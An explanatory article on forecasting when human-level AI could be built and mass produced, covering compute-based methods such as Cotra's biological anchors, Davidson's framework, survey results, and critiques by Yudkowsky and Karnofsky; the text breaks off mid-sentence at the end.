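# Forecasting when human-level AI could be mass produced

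## What is being forecast

Forecasts of human-level AI give a date, or a range of dates, for when computer systems will be able to do nearly all cognitive tasks at least as well as a skilled human. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Tom Davidson, 2023) counts as cognitive any part of a job that the human brain does, or that someone could in principle do remotely. A plumber's job is partly cognitive by this definition, because he has to make sense of what he sees under the sink. Whether and when such systems could run in large numbers, at a price that competes with wages, is a separate question.

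One long-standing method compares computers with brains. Ajeya Cotra used it in her 2020 draft report to guess how much computation AI needs from "biological anchors", quantities such as the computation a brain does in a lifetime. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she described earlier versions of the method. In the 1990s Marvin Minsky, Ray Kurzweil and others estimated the brain's computing power, followed the falling price of hardware, and expected human-level AI once a computer that powerful cost something like $1,000 or $10,000. Their forecasts tended to fall between 2010 and 2030.

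### Training and running

Cotra thinks those dates were too early because the forecasts left out most of the cost. A computer as powerful as a brain also needs a program that makes it behave like one, and finding that program may cost far more than running it.

Developers today find the program by training, which means adjusting the numerical settings of a large model over a vast number of examples until it performs well. They pay for training once, but the cost of running the finished model grows with the number of copies at work. The model is a file, so whoever holds it can load it onto more machines without training it again. A second copy of a software lawyer could be added with only an available computer, without the law school that each new human lawyer needs.

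The computation needed to train a model and to run it is measured in arithmetic operations. A FLOP is one such operation by a computer, and FLOP/s is the number it does per second. Training compute is the total FLOP used to train the model, and running compute (or inference compute) is the FLOP/s that one copy of the finished model needs. Epoch AI, a research organisation, notes in its illustrated guide to Cotra's report that Google's language model PaLM took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. A machine doing 10^15 FLOP/s would need 79 years for that, and a thousand such machines would need about a month. Because these quantities are so large and uncertain, forecasters count in orders of magnitude, meaning factors of ten, so a thousand machines are three orders of magnitude more than one.

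Counting FLOP alone leaves out algorithmic progress, the yearly fall in the computation needed to reach a given capability. Davidson therefore multiplies physical compute by the quality of the software and calls the product effective compute. If the methods of 2025 get ten times as much out of each operation as those of 2020, a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 2025 counts as 10^27 FLOP in 2020 terms. This measure is convenient, but not everyone will accept its assumption that some amount of computation, however enormous, would have been enough to produce human-level AI with the ideas of 2020, and that later ideas only reduce the amount needed.

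### Three events

Forecasts often conflate three events that could happen years apart. One is when a laboratory first has a working human-level system, at whatever expense. Another is when an AI project could afford the computation to train such a system. The third is when mass production becomes possible, meaning that many copies could work at once for about what it costs to employ people.

Cotra's model estimates the year in which a project could afford to train a sufficiently capable AI model, and she uses that year as a proxy for when such AI will arrive. As she told Filan, it might arrive sooner if developers can build it by combining specialised models or hand-writing some of the code. It might also arrive later if they can pay for the computation but lack the data or training environments.

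Whether an AI system that exists can be mass produced depends on its running cost and the supply of chips. Davidson treats these limits more carefully than most forecasters do. He says AI can "readily perform" a task if organisations could switch the task over to it profitably, and could do so within a year if they made that a priority. It can "readily automate" the task if there is also enough computing capacity to replace every human who now does it. Neither term implies that anyone has made the switch. In a companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson guesses that AI that could automate a fifth of cognitive tasks would arrive about three years before AI that could automate all of them. He thinks actual automation would take about ten years to spread from a fifth of these tasks to all of them, provided the systems do what people want.

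### Four targets and a thousand-dollar hour

Cotra forecasts transformative AI (TAI), which she defines as AI whose effect on the world is comparable to or larger than that of the industrial revolution. She makes this concrete as economic growth ten times faster than today's, so that the world economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every twenty-five. Davidson forecasts AI that can readily perform 100% of cognitive tasks, which he calls artificial general intelligence (AGI), and then AI that can readily automate all of them.

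In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed researchers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). They defined HLMI as achieved when unaided machines "can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and asked respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption.

In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson writes about whole brain emulation, which means scanning a human brain and running a computer model that has the same connections and is accurate enough to behave as that brain would. Hanson calls the result an em. He expects ems to displace humans in most jobs once manufacturers can make them cheaply, and thinks the world economy might then double every few weeks.

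These definitions sound alike but can give different answers about the same system. Suppose a laboratory builds a system that does every desk job as well as a good professional and costs $1,000 an hour to run. Most people would say that human-level AI exists, but few firms would use it. Running one copy for 2,000 hours a year would cost $2 million, so the world's annual pay for labour, roughly $50 trillion on Davidson's rounding, would cover only 25 million copies.

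| Target | Is cost part of the definition? | Is the number of copies? | Does the $1,000-an-hour system qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI | Only through the effect on growth | Only through the effect on growth | Probably not |
| AI that can readily perform all cognitive tasks | Yes, the switch has to be profitable | No | No, on a strict reading |
| AI that can readily automate all cognitive tasks | Yes | Yes, enough to replace every human worker | No |
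| High-level machine intelligence | Yes, cheaper than humans | No | No |
| Whole brain emulation | No | No | Yes, if it copies a brain |

The system most clearly fails to qualify as HLMI, because it is too expensive and cannot do physical work such as wiring a house. Grace and colleagues think some respondents may have left out physical work when they pictured "tasks". Wording matters a good deal here, since a nearly identical question about occupations produced a median date almost seventy years later. It is less clear whether the system meets Davidson's measure. Hardly any employer could switch to it at a profit, which should rule it out, but Davidson lists the cost at which AI does a task among the things his measure leaves unclear. A reader who considered only ability would say that AGI had arrived.

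For TAI, the answer depends on what work the expensive system does. Cotra's estimate is based on the idea of a "virtual human" who does remote work about as well, as cheaply and as quickly as a person, and the system in the example costs far more than that. But some work is worth more than $1,000 an hour, and that may well include research that makes AI cheaper to run. Enough of that research could bring about TAI. Her proxy date would have passed either way, since someone has evidently paid for the training.

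### A working standard for mass production

The forecasters share no threshold for mass production, so any comparison between them has to supply one. The standard used here has no authority beyond its usefulness for that purpose. It has two tests:

- Number: at least a million human-level systems can run at the same time.
- Cost: each of them does an hour's work for no more than a human's hourly wage.

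When it takes several running copies to do the cognitive work of one person, those copies together count as one human-equivalent. The system's hourly cost is compared with the wage of whoever would otherwise do the job, so a system that costs $60 an hour may be cheap enough for legal work but not for clerical work.

A million copies is a round number, more than a laboratory demonstration would need but far fewer than it would take to replace everyone. This standard is therefore easier to meet than Davidson's 100% automation. It is stricter than HLMI in one respect, because a cheap system limited to a few hundred copies would fail. The tests of quantity and price are not wholly independent, since buyers will bid up the hourly price if chips are scarce.

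At $1,000 against a wage of $50, the system in the example fails the cost test by a factor of twenty, but it might not fail for long. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's own results, GPT-6.2 Astra, launched in November 2026, beat September's GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional assignments at less than a third of the cost. Three cuts of that size would take $1,000 below $40. This is one company's figure on one test, and the systems tested may be well short of human level, but it is a reason not to assume a long wait between the first human-level system and cheap ones.

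### Reading a date, and who wants one

A serious forecast assigns probabilities to a range of possible years, usually with some left over for "never". Cotra's 2020 forecast, as Epoch AI tabulates it, gives transformative AI (TAI) about an 8% chance of arriving before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. Her median date, the year by which the chance reaches 50%, is 2052. That date is a poor prediction of when TAI will arrive, though people quote medians that way, because 22% of the probability lies after 2100 or at never. Two forecasters with the same median of 2050 can also assign different probabilities to TAI arriving by 2032, and so disagree about whether to plan for it.

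Grace and colleagues built the curve from three pairs of years and probabilities given by each respondent, for instance the years by which they thought HLMI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. They fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each respondent's three points and then averaged the curves. A wide result can therefore mean that everyone is unsure, or that people who are each fairly sure disagree. Respondents also had to assume that science continues without major disruption, so the forecast does not account for a war or a ban on research.

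Which part of the curve matters depends on who is using the forecast. Cotra wrote for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, which funds work on the dangers of AI. Its decisions depended on the early end of the curve, where the question was whether there was a plausible case for TAI within ten or twenty years. She told Filan that if the plausible range had been forty to eighty years, slower investments such as work with high-school students would have looked better, and the people worth talking to might have been the parents of future AI researchers.

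Developers' own rules have begun to depend on which milestones have been reached. Anthropic's safety policy, for example, has a threshold for dramatic acceleration of AI progress. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Cotra, who now works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, as saying that Anthropic appears to have crossed it already. Economists such as Hanson care most about when copies of human-level AI become cheap, because wages and growth would change then.

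Philosophers who study digital minds consider how many copies there could be. *Digital Minds*, by Mogensen, Saad and Butlin, defines them as conscious individuals whose mental states depend on an inorganic computer. If such minds are possible and profitable to make, their population could grow very quickly because software is easy to copy, and even a handful of affordable minds could soon multiply until they outnumber humans. Human-level ability would not show that a system is conscious, and the paper leaves open whether conscious systems would have any commercial value. Estimating how many digital minds there could be still requires a forecast of how many systems could run.

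### Where AI stands in late 2026

Most of the forecasts in later sections date from 2020 to 2023, and AI systems have changed a great deal since. Davidson, for example, started from the judgement that the AI of 2023 could readily automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks.

Mathematics has moved furthest. The researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in late 2023 expected AI to need about 27 years to solve a long-standing open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. In November 2026 Levent Alpoge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) quotes the technology site Ars Technica as saying that the proof "seems to be solid". A human took part, so the survey's milestone has not strictly been met, but a forecaster who still expects it in 2050 would need to explain why.

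In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) tried six models on ordinary tasks from Epoch AI's own operations. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, not even the two models at the top of its capabilities index.

Claims that human-level AI has arrived therefore need care. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people would look back on about this time as the moment AGI arrived. The model scored 99.9% on the ARC Prize Foundation's puzzle benchmark, but Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that the foundation does not regard a near-perfect score as proof of AGI. With neutral software around it, the model scored 62.7%.

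The pace of progress is also disputed. Mowshowitz reports that METR investigated Anthropic from the inside and estimated that capabilities there are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks most of the acceleration probably comes from AI that does AI research. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google and finds that the tasks AI can complete in real research are much shorter than benchmark trends imply, and that the gap is widening.

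## Estimating how much computation human-level AI needs

A forecast that treats computation as the main obstacle to human-level AI needs an estimate of how much computation is required. The oldest approach uses the number of operations the brain performs per second. Minsky, Kurzweil and others based their early dates on this number.

### Matching the brain's speed

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the brain performs about 10^13 operations per second by scaling up from the retina, which scientists understood better than most brain tissue. He then extended the trend in computer hardware and expected machines to match people by about 2010. Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, and Kurzweil expected computers to pass for human in conversation by 2029. In 2009 Shane Legg, who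 later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, reasoned partly from the growth of computing power and gave 2025 as the most likely year for human-level AI, with a mean of 2028.

Moravec was right about the hardware. Supercomputers passed 10^13 operations per second before 2010, but matching software did not exist. Kurzweil's date and Legg's mean are still in the future, and both look much more reasonable in 2026 than they did ten years ago. This only weakly supports the method, because a poor argument can still produce a roughly correct date.

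The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated how much computation it would take to match the brain in a report for Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). One of his methods counts the signals passing through synapses, the connections between neurons. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and each passes on a signal between once every ten seconds and twice a second, for a total of very roughly 10^13 to 10^15 signals per second. If a computer needs between 1 and 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of each signal, reproducing all of them takes between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s would be enough to do what the brain does, given the right software, and gave less than a 10% chance that it would take more than 10^21 FLOP/s.

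This estimate is for the compute needed to run a model. The compute needed to train one also depends on how much experience it needs, since each second of experience takes at least as much compute as a second of running. A person takes about a billion seconds to grow up, while evolution took hundreds of millions of years, with a vast number of animals alive throughout. With the same figure for the brain's speed, training takes about 10^24 FLOP if the model needs only as much experience as one person, and about 10^41 FLOP if it needs as much as all those animals had. These totals differ by seventeen orders of magnitude, far more than the four orders of magnitude of uncertainty in Carlsmith's estimate.

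### A lifetime or all of evolution

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, makes six guesses, called anchors, at how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 algorithms, and gives each a probability. She accounts for later improvements in algorithms when she converts the computation requirement into a date.

Cotra's lifetime anchor assumes that a person takes about a billion seconds (32 years) to get from birth to peak productivity. At 10^15 FLOP/s, this comes to 10^24 FLOP, only about ten times what DeepMind had used to train AlphaStar, a system that plays the video game StarCraft. She then multiplies the total by a thousand, a factor she admits is somewhat arbitrary, to get 10^27 FLOP.

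Cotra has several reasons for moving the estimate upwards. Models already needed far more data than people do. Reading the training text of the language model GPT-3 at human speed would take about a hundred of these 32-year lifetimes. Babies may also be born with useful expectations about faces or solid objects that a model has to learn from scratch. Finally, Cotra cites a brief comparison by her adviser Paul Christiano, in which human technology tended to cost 1,000 to 100,000 times more to manufacture than its counterparts in nature.

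Even after this adjustment, she doubted the anchor, mainly because it implied a good chance that some company could already have trained a transformative model for between $30 million and $1 billion, and none had. She therefore ruled out any requirement below AlphaStar's 10^23 FLOP and gave less probability to requirements between that and 10^27. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and raised its median to 10^28. PaLM has since given more reason to doubt the unadjusted figure. Training it took more computation than a brain performs in 32 years on Carlsmith's central estimate, and it was nowhere near transformative.

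The evolution anchor is the total computation performed by all animal brains since the first neurons appeared about 600 million years (10^16 seconds) ago. Cotra reasons that the average ancestor was tiny, so she treats the whole animal kingdom as 10^21 nematodes, which are small worms, each performing 10^4 FLOP/s. Together they perform 10^25 FLOP/s, or 10^41 FLOP over the whole period. Adding human brains would barely change this total, because seven billion of them perform about 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s, slightly less than the worms, and humans didn't exist for nearly all of that time.

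Cotra thinks researchers could improve on natural selection, because population sizes in nature depend on how many animals a habitat can feed, and survival is a noisy test of intelligence. But her count also leaves things out, such as whatever came before true neurons. She assumes these errors offset each other and keeps 10^41 as the median. She calls this "an easy fudge" and spent less time on this anchor than on any other.

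### The neural-network anchors

Most of Cotra's probability goes to anchors that combine the brain's speed with evidence about how neural networks learn. They use one formula:

Training compute = F × H × K × P^α

- F is the FLOP that the model performs per subjective second. As Epoch AI explains it, a subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person handles in one second, which for text is three or four words.
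- H is the effective horizon length, in subjective seconds. It is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse.
- P is the number of parameters, the adjustable settings inside the model.
- K and α are constants that describe how the need for data grows with the number of parameters. Cotra's central values are about 1,700 and 0.8.

Cotra's effective horizon length describes how often a model gets useful feedback during training. It is easy to confuse with the time horizon that METR measures, which is the length of task a finished model can complete.

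For example, Cotra assumes that F, the computation a transformative model would use, is about 10^16 FLOP per subjective second. This is ten times Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, because AI designs in 2020 seemed less efficient than nature's.

A typical network performs 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time it processes an input, and it would need to process 0.1 to 10 inputs per second to keep up with human speech and reactions. A model that performs 10^16 FLOP per second would therefore have between 10^13 and 10^17 parameters (P). Models with fewer parameters need less data, which gives developers a reason to prefer them. Cotra settles on about 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly below the number of synapses in the brain.

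Raising 3 × 10^14 to the power 0.8 gives about 3.8 × 10^11, and multiplying by 1,700 gives 6.5 × 10^14 data points, or about two for every parameter. If the horizon is one subjective year (3.2 × 10^7 seconds), each data point requires 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP, which is more than AlphaStar's entire training used. The total is then about 2 × 10^38 FLOP.

The hand calculation comes close to Cotra's median for the long horizon, which is 10^38, but it is further off for shorter horizons. With a horizon of 8.8 hours, the middle of her medium range, it gives 2 × 10^35, compared with her 3 × 10^34. With 32 seconds, the middle of her short range, it gives 2 × 10^32, compared with her 10^31. Some of the difference may arise because she multiplies whole probability distributions, and when distributions are lopsided, the product of their medians generally isn't the median of their product. Rebuilding the model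 by hand is likely to give results that are off by a factor of about ten.

The three neural-network anchors differ only in H. The short horizon runs from 1 second to about 17 minutes, the medium from there to about 1.7 weeks, and the long from there to about 32 years. Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty, and thought differing intuitions about it were an important reason the people she talked to disagreed about dates.

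The argument for a short horizon is that a model can get immediate feedback on most of what it has to learn. Cotra's example is a model that handles customer service calls. Developers could first train it to predict the next word in a large amount of ordinary text, then adjust it on transcripts of real calls. Much of what the model has to learn is how to produce sensible English, and it gets feedback on that at every word. Several researchers told Cotra it was plausible that learning to predict what comes next would account for most of the computation used in training.

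Cotra's argument for a long horizon starts with how inefficiently current methods learn. Professional StarCraft players train for a few years, whereas AlphaStar needed 400,000 subjective years of play. A model that could take over any job or advance an unfamiliar field of science would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person. Cotra doubts that anyone will write a learning rule that good by hand, so developers would have to train the model to be a good learner, which researchers call meta-learning. Natural selection improved animals' ability to learn over generations that lasted months or years, and it may take about that long to see which of two similar learners is better.

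There may be ways around this. Human overseers could reward a model for steps they expect to turn out well, just as parents praise homework long before it brings any benefit. Developers could also train a model on short steps of reasoning and chain these together into long decisions. They have since moved partly in this direction, with models that use more computation to reason before they answer. Cotra also points out that OpenAI's system for the game Dota learned to play well with a horizon of about two minutes, although a match lasts about twenty.

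The average horizon is very sensitive to assumptions about the mixture of horizons. In one of Cotra's toy models, a fixed share of the training data goes to the shortest horizon, the same share of the remainder goes to a horizon ten times longer, and so on up to about 32 years. The average horizon is 4.4 years if the share is 20% and 15 minutes if it is 80%, and forecasters can't determine the share from biology.

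The other half of the formula, which describes how data needs grow with model size, is also uncertain. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* points out that published measurements of this relationship vary widely, and that many are probably wrong even though world-class teams made them. The most careful large measurement for language, which DeepMind made with its Chinchilla models, gave an exponent of 1, while Cotra uses 0.8. For a model with 3 × 10^14 parameters, that change would multiply the data requirement by nearly 800 if K stayed the same. A proper refit would also lower K, so the real difference is smaller, but the piece still makes a reasonable case for doubting that horizon length is very useful for forecasting.

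### The genome anchor

The genome anchor keeps the brain-like speed and the long horizon but uses far fewer parameters. Evolution searched over genomes rather than specifying each synapse, and a human genome holds only about 7.5 × 10^8 bytes of information. Cotra uses that number for the parameter count P, with a horizon of 1 to 32 subjective years, and gets a median of 3 × 10^33 FLOP.

Taken literally, this requires researchers to design a network with around a million times more computation per parameter than usual, and Cotra is quite sceptical that they could do so quickly. She is more sympathetic to another reading, in which the model is an ordinary large network and the genome indicates how much of its training has to involve long horizons. The network might learn most things from quick feedback and need slow feedback for only about 10^9 parameters' worth of learning.

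Cotra tests both readings on the smaller problem of training a model to master an unfamiliar video game in about an hour, as a person can. She assumes this takes a model about a tenth the size of a mouse's brain. The ordinary neural-network formula gives about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or $200 million at her 2020 prices, so it is unsurprising that nobody had done it. Mice have genomes about as long as ours, and using the genome as the guide, the estimate falls to between $2 million and $3 million. Researchers had tried meta-learning and had not produced such a model, which Cotra counts as substantial evidence against the anchor. That evidence reflects the state of research in 2020, and any such test needs repeating as models improve.

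### From six anchors to one distribution

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 32 years of one brain, times about 1,000 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Formula, 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | Formula, with 7.5 × 10^8 parameters | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Formula, 17 minutes to 1.7 weeks | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
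| Neural network, long horizon | Formula, 1.7 weeks to 32 years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these is enough | No estimate | | 10% |

These figures come from Cotra's own report, and second-hand accounts sometimes differ. Epoch AI's guide, for example, reverses the weights of the short and long horizons.

Cotra set the weights partly by starting with the largest estimate and working down. She gave a 90% chance that the computation of evolution, or less, would be enough, because machine learning had already far outperformed evolution on particular skills. AlphaStar's entire training took less computation than the animal kingdom performs in a second, so if training were only as efficient as evolution, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the first jellyfish-like animals. She then gave an 80% chance that the long-horizon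 requirement, or less, would be enough, which leaves 10% for evolution. She calls the long horizon a "naive default" because it takes the standard assumption at nearly every step and allows for no shortcuts. The medium horizon gets the most weight because she expects some shortcuts to work.

Adding up the weights, starting with the anchor that needs the least computation, gives a total of 35% before the medium-horizon anchor is included and 65% after, so the median of the combined distribution is around 10^34 or 10^35 FLOP. These weights are judgements, and Cotra expected other people's to differ. The choice of weights may matter less than it seems to. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander reports that the high and low anchors largely cancel out, and that a forecaster who kept only the brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days would get almost the same dates.

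### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since long before the current boom, rejected the approach altogether in 2021. He did so in a long essay made up mostly of imaginary conversations, in which he argues first with Moravec and eventually with Open Philanthropy. His argument comes to roughly this:

1. The date of human-level AI depends on how much computing power is available, on how much people know about building minds, and on how much computing power a mind requires at any given level of knowledge.
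2. Computing power follows a fairly steady trend. Knowledge is much harder to measure, and about the way the requirement falls as knowledge grows we know almost nothing.
3. Ignorance of any one of these inputs is enough to make the date worthless.
4. Biology cannot fill the gap, because brains do not compute as chips do, and evolution did not look for minds as researchers do.
5. Researchers will probably find a quite different and much cheaper method before the current one becomes affordable at the scale Cotra describes.

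The anchors provide very little evidence about when human-level AI will arrive, and anyone who uses them will predict dates that are too late.

He supports the fourth premise partly with technical arguments. Neurons rarely fire more than 200 times a second, so the brain has to do a huge amount of its work in parallel, while chips can perform billions of steps a second in sequence. A fast serial machine can imitate a slow parallel one, but not the other way round, so some tasks that require a great deal of computation in a brain should require little in a computer. He also notes that the brain's computation uses roughly half a million times more energy than the thermodynamic minimum. If the brain's hardware is that far from ideal, he sees no reason to expect its much younger software for general intelligence to be close to ideal.

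This is a good argument against treating the brain's FLOP/s as the minimum a mind could need. It is weaker against Cotra's estimate, because she bases the data requirement mostly on measurements of neural networks and puts 35% of her probability on requirements well below her central one. Yudkowsky replies that those measurements describe the methods of 2020, and that averaging the anchors, however carefully, does not make them relevant to the methods of 2040. He thought that Open Philanthropy should have discarded the estimate and started over after listing so many ways it could be wrong, and that a long, careful report would only make the number seem more reliable than it was.

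Much therefore depends on the fifth premise, which has not come true so far. Alexander sees no shift of the kind Yudkowsky seemed to predict. The largest change he can identify is the arrival, around 2024, of models that do more computation when answering, and he does not think it was large enough to count. Most improvement since 2020 has come from more computation and steadily better use of it, as Cotra assumed. Yudkowsky's timing has held up better than his account of how progress would happen. He expected AI before the 2050s because either the current approach would pay off early or people would find another, and Alexander thinks the first is happening. According to Alexander's earlier essay, *Biological Anchors* (2022), Yudkowsky had offered the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously.

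### Karnofsky's reply

Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, answered Yudkowsky in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. He thought most of the criticism was about assumptions that Cotra explicitly does not make about how transformative AI will be built and how closely her estimates of computation should determine anyone's overall view of when it will arrive.

In his fuller defence, *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky concedes that Cotra proceeds as if developers will train one enormous model by trial and error on the hardest tasks, and that they almost certainly won't. He expects narrower systems to spread through the economy first, bringing in money and training data, until some combination of them can do most scientific research. He also agrees that computation is probably not the only obstacle, and that a breakthrough inspired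 by neuroscience could make the giant training runs unnecessary.

In his view, all this would be fatal to a model that tried to identify the most likely year. A climate model includes every major influence on temperature and so produces a best guess, but Cotra leaves out influences that everyone can already see. Karnofsky uses the anchors to decide which probabilities a reasonable person could defend:

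| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's own probability | What he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | About two in three | One in three to 90% |

His reasoning for 2060 is that, on Cotra's projections, developers will be able to afford training runs about as large as anyone can imagine needing, with models ten times the size of a brain and tasks that are very expensive to attempt even once. They will also have had forty years to work on everything else. By 2100 they could afford to repeat the computation of evolution. Anyone who still thinks transformative AI is unlikely by then has to explain what, other than a lack of computation, would be delaying it.

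Yudkowsky denies that the brain sets a minimum, and that people who don't know what they are doing will succeed just because they have a great deal of computing power. *Biological bounds on requirements for human-level AI* argues the opposite, that brains and the process that produced them are the only examples of human-level ability we have, and so the only possible source of reasonable bounds. That seems right, but the only available evidence can still be weak. The late bound is more convincing than the early one because it assumes only that decades of abundant computation would probably be enough.

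The early limit has held up less well. Karnofsky wrote in 2021 that he would have a hard time understanding someone who put more than 50% on arrival by 2036. Alexander describes current discussion as ranging from the late 2020s to the 2040s, so many informed people must now hold views near or beyond that limit.

### How firm is the evolution anchor?

The late bound depends on the evolution anchor, which Cotra put at 10^41 FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt collected the published criticisms of the anchor in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* and recorded how far each would move that estimate. They wrote the paper part-time over two months in a mentorship programme in 2023 and regard it as a draft.

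Several critics point out that animals evolved in an environment, so repeating evolution would require simulating an environment as well as brains. Nuño Sempere's estimates of the computation this would add range from 5 × 10^27 to at least 4 × 10^29 FLOP, which is negligible next to the evolution anchor's 10^41. Another critic estimates that simulating the whole Earth down to its molecules would take 10^60 FLOP, which would make the anchor's computation unattainable.

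Ege Erdil points out that only planets where intelligence evolved have anyone on them to estimate how hard it was. If Earth was unusually lucky, a typical rerun of its history would not produce intelligence, and researchers might need up to a million times more computation than evolution used here. Marius Hobbhahn, by contrast, thinks evolution searches so inefficiently that the evolution anchor deserves a weight of 3% instead of 10%.

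Ahuja and Schmidt's own estimate adapts one by Erdil, who calculated how much computation the sunlight that reached the Earth could power at the Landauer limit, the least energy that physics allows for erasing a bit of information. Erdil's result was 10^45 FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt instead use the rate at which a human brain, or a whole human body, turns energy into computation. This gives 6 × 10^40 FLOP using the brain's rate and 2 × 10^40 FLOP using the body's, both a little below Cotra's figure. They consider these cautious upper limits, since most things that sunlight falls on process information less efficiently than a person does.

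It is reassuring that such a different method gives nearly the same estimate, but the agreement covers only the computation that evolution actually used. Ahuja and Schmidt note that critics rarely separate this from the computation people would need to simulate something like evolution. Their energy budget sets no limit on the simulation, because a computer may need far more energy to simulate a river than the river received from the sun. They spent about fifteen hours trying to work out the simplest world in which intelligence could evolve, and gave up. Their correction also has little effect on the overall forecast, since it lowers by a factor of five an anchor that has a tenth of the weight.

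### Starting from scaling laws instead

Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* uses scaling laws instead of biology to bound the computation needed to train a transformative model. Scaling laws describe the regular way a language model's errors in predicting text fall as training compute grows. The approach follows a framework that Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu published in 2023.

The method estimates how long a passage a judge would have to read to tell the model's writing from a person's. The better the model predicts human text, the longer the passage has to be. A forecaster picks a length that corresponds to valuable work, such as a scientific paper, and uses the scaling law to find how much training compute would make the model's writing indistinguishable from a person's over that length. A model that writes papers nobody can tell from a scientist's should be able to do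 much of what the scientist does. The result is an upper bound, because a model might do useful research with less compute than perfect imitation requires.

*Now this is forecasting* contrasts this method, which predicts performance from measurements of AI models, with Cotra's anchors, which estimate it through an analogy with brains. The measurements have problems too, including inconsistencies in the Chinchilla data the method relies on, and forecasters have to extrapolate far beyond the models that were measured. They also have to choose the length of the passage. A page would require much less computation than a book, and no scaling law determines which is long enough to count as doing a person's job.

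## Projecting when that computation becomes affordable

In Cotra's combined distribution, the median estimate for training a transformative model with the methods of 2020 is around 10^34 or 10^35 FLOP. AlphaStar's training run, the most expensive in any published paper at the time, used about 10^23 FLOP and cost about $1 million. In the second half of her report, Cotra estimates how quickly cheaper computation, bigger budgets and better algorithms could close this gap of eleven or twelve orders of magnitude. She gives each factor a starting value, a rate of improvement and a ceiling, and each curve levels off as it nears its ceiling.

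### What the largest project could buy

Cotra estimates that a dollar bought 10^17 FLOP in 2020 and expects that amount to double every 2.5 years. That rate is slightly faster than the trend from 2010 to 2018 but slower than Moore's law, the rule of thumb that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. At that rate, a dollar would buy 4 × 10^17 FLOP in 2025. She sets a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP per dollar, about 2.5 million times the 2025 amount, but this ceiling is very uncertain.

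Her spending estimates cover only the final training run, not salaries or earlier experiments. She thought unpublished runs might already have cost $2 million to $8 million in 2020. She expected spending to rise rapidly to $1 billion by 2025, then double every two years, reaching about $180 billion in 2040. She argued that companies could pay this much because the largest technology firms each held around $100 billion in cash and could borrow several hundred billion more.

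Cotra derives the ceiling on spending from the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, which suggest that a government can devote about 0.75% of GDP to one project for four years. Transformative AI would be worth more than either, so she raises this to 1% for five years, or 5% of one year's GDP in total. If the whole project costs five times as much as the final training run, that run can cost 1% of GDP. She applies this to the country with the largest economy and assumes its GDP grows by 3% a year.

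Forecasters have disagreed widely about these inputs. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares them with predictions from a tournament that included superforecasters, people with unusually good records at prediction. The superforecasters expected computation to get cheaper more slowly than Cotra did, with its price halving about every four years. Their median forecast for the cost of the most expensive training run by 2024 was $35 million. However, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* cites a comparison with later measurements in which even Cotra's overall growth rate was too low.

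### How fast the requirement falls

Cotra's main evidence on how fast algorithms improve was a study by Hernandez and Brown (2020), who retrained a series of image-recognition models until each matched AlexNet, the leading model of 2012. By 2019 this took 44 times less computation than in 2012, so the computation needed had halved about every 16 months.

Cotra assumes slower progress than this, with a halving time of two to three and a half years. A commenter on *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) quotes her reasons. Large groups of researchers could work directly on a narrow benchmark such as image recognition, but nobody had a transformative model to improve, so progress towards one would have to come as a by-product of other work. Progress might also require separate advances in vision, language and the control of movement. She says there is "massive room for judgment"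 in how far to adjust the measured rate, and that some readers will prefer to adjust it in the other direction.

The rate and the ceiling depend on the anchor. Cotra assumes that a harder problem leaves more room for improvement, so the lifetime anchor can fall by a factor of about 100 and the evolution anchor by about 100,000.

### Working out a crossing year

A project can afford the training run in year t when

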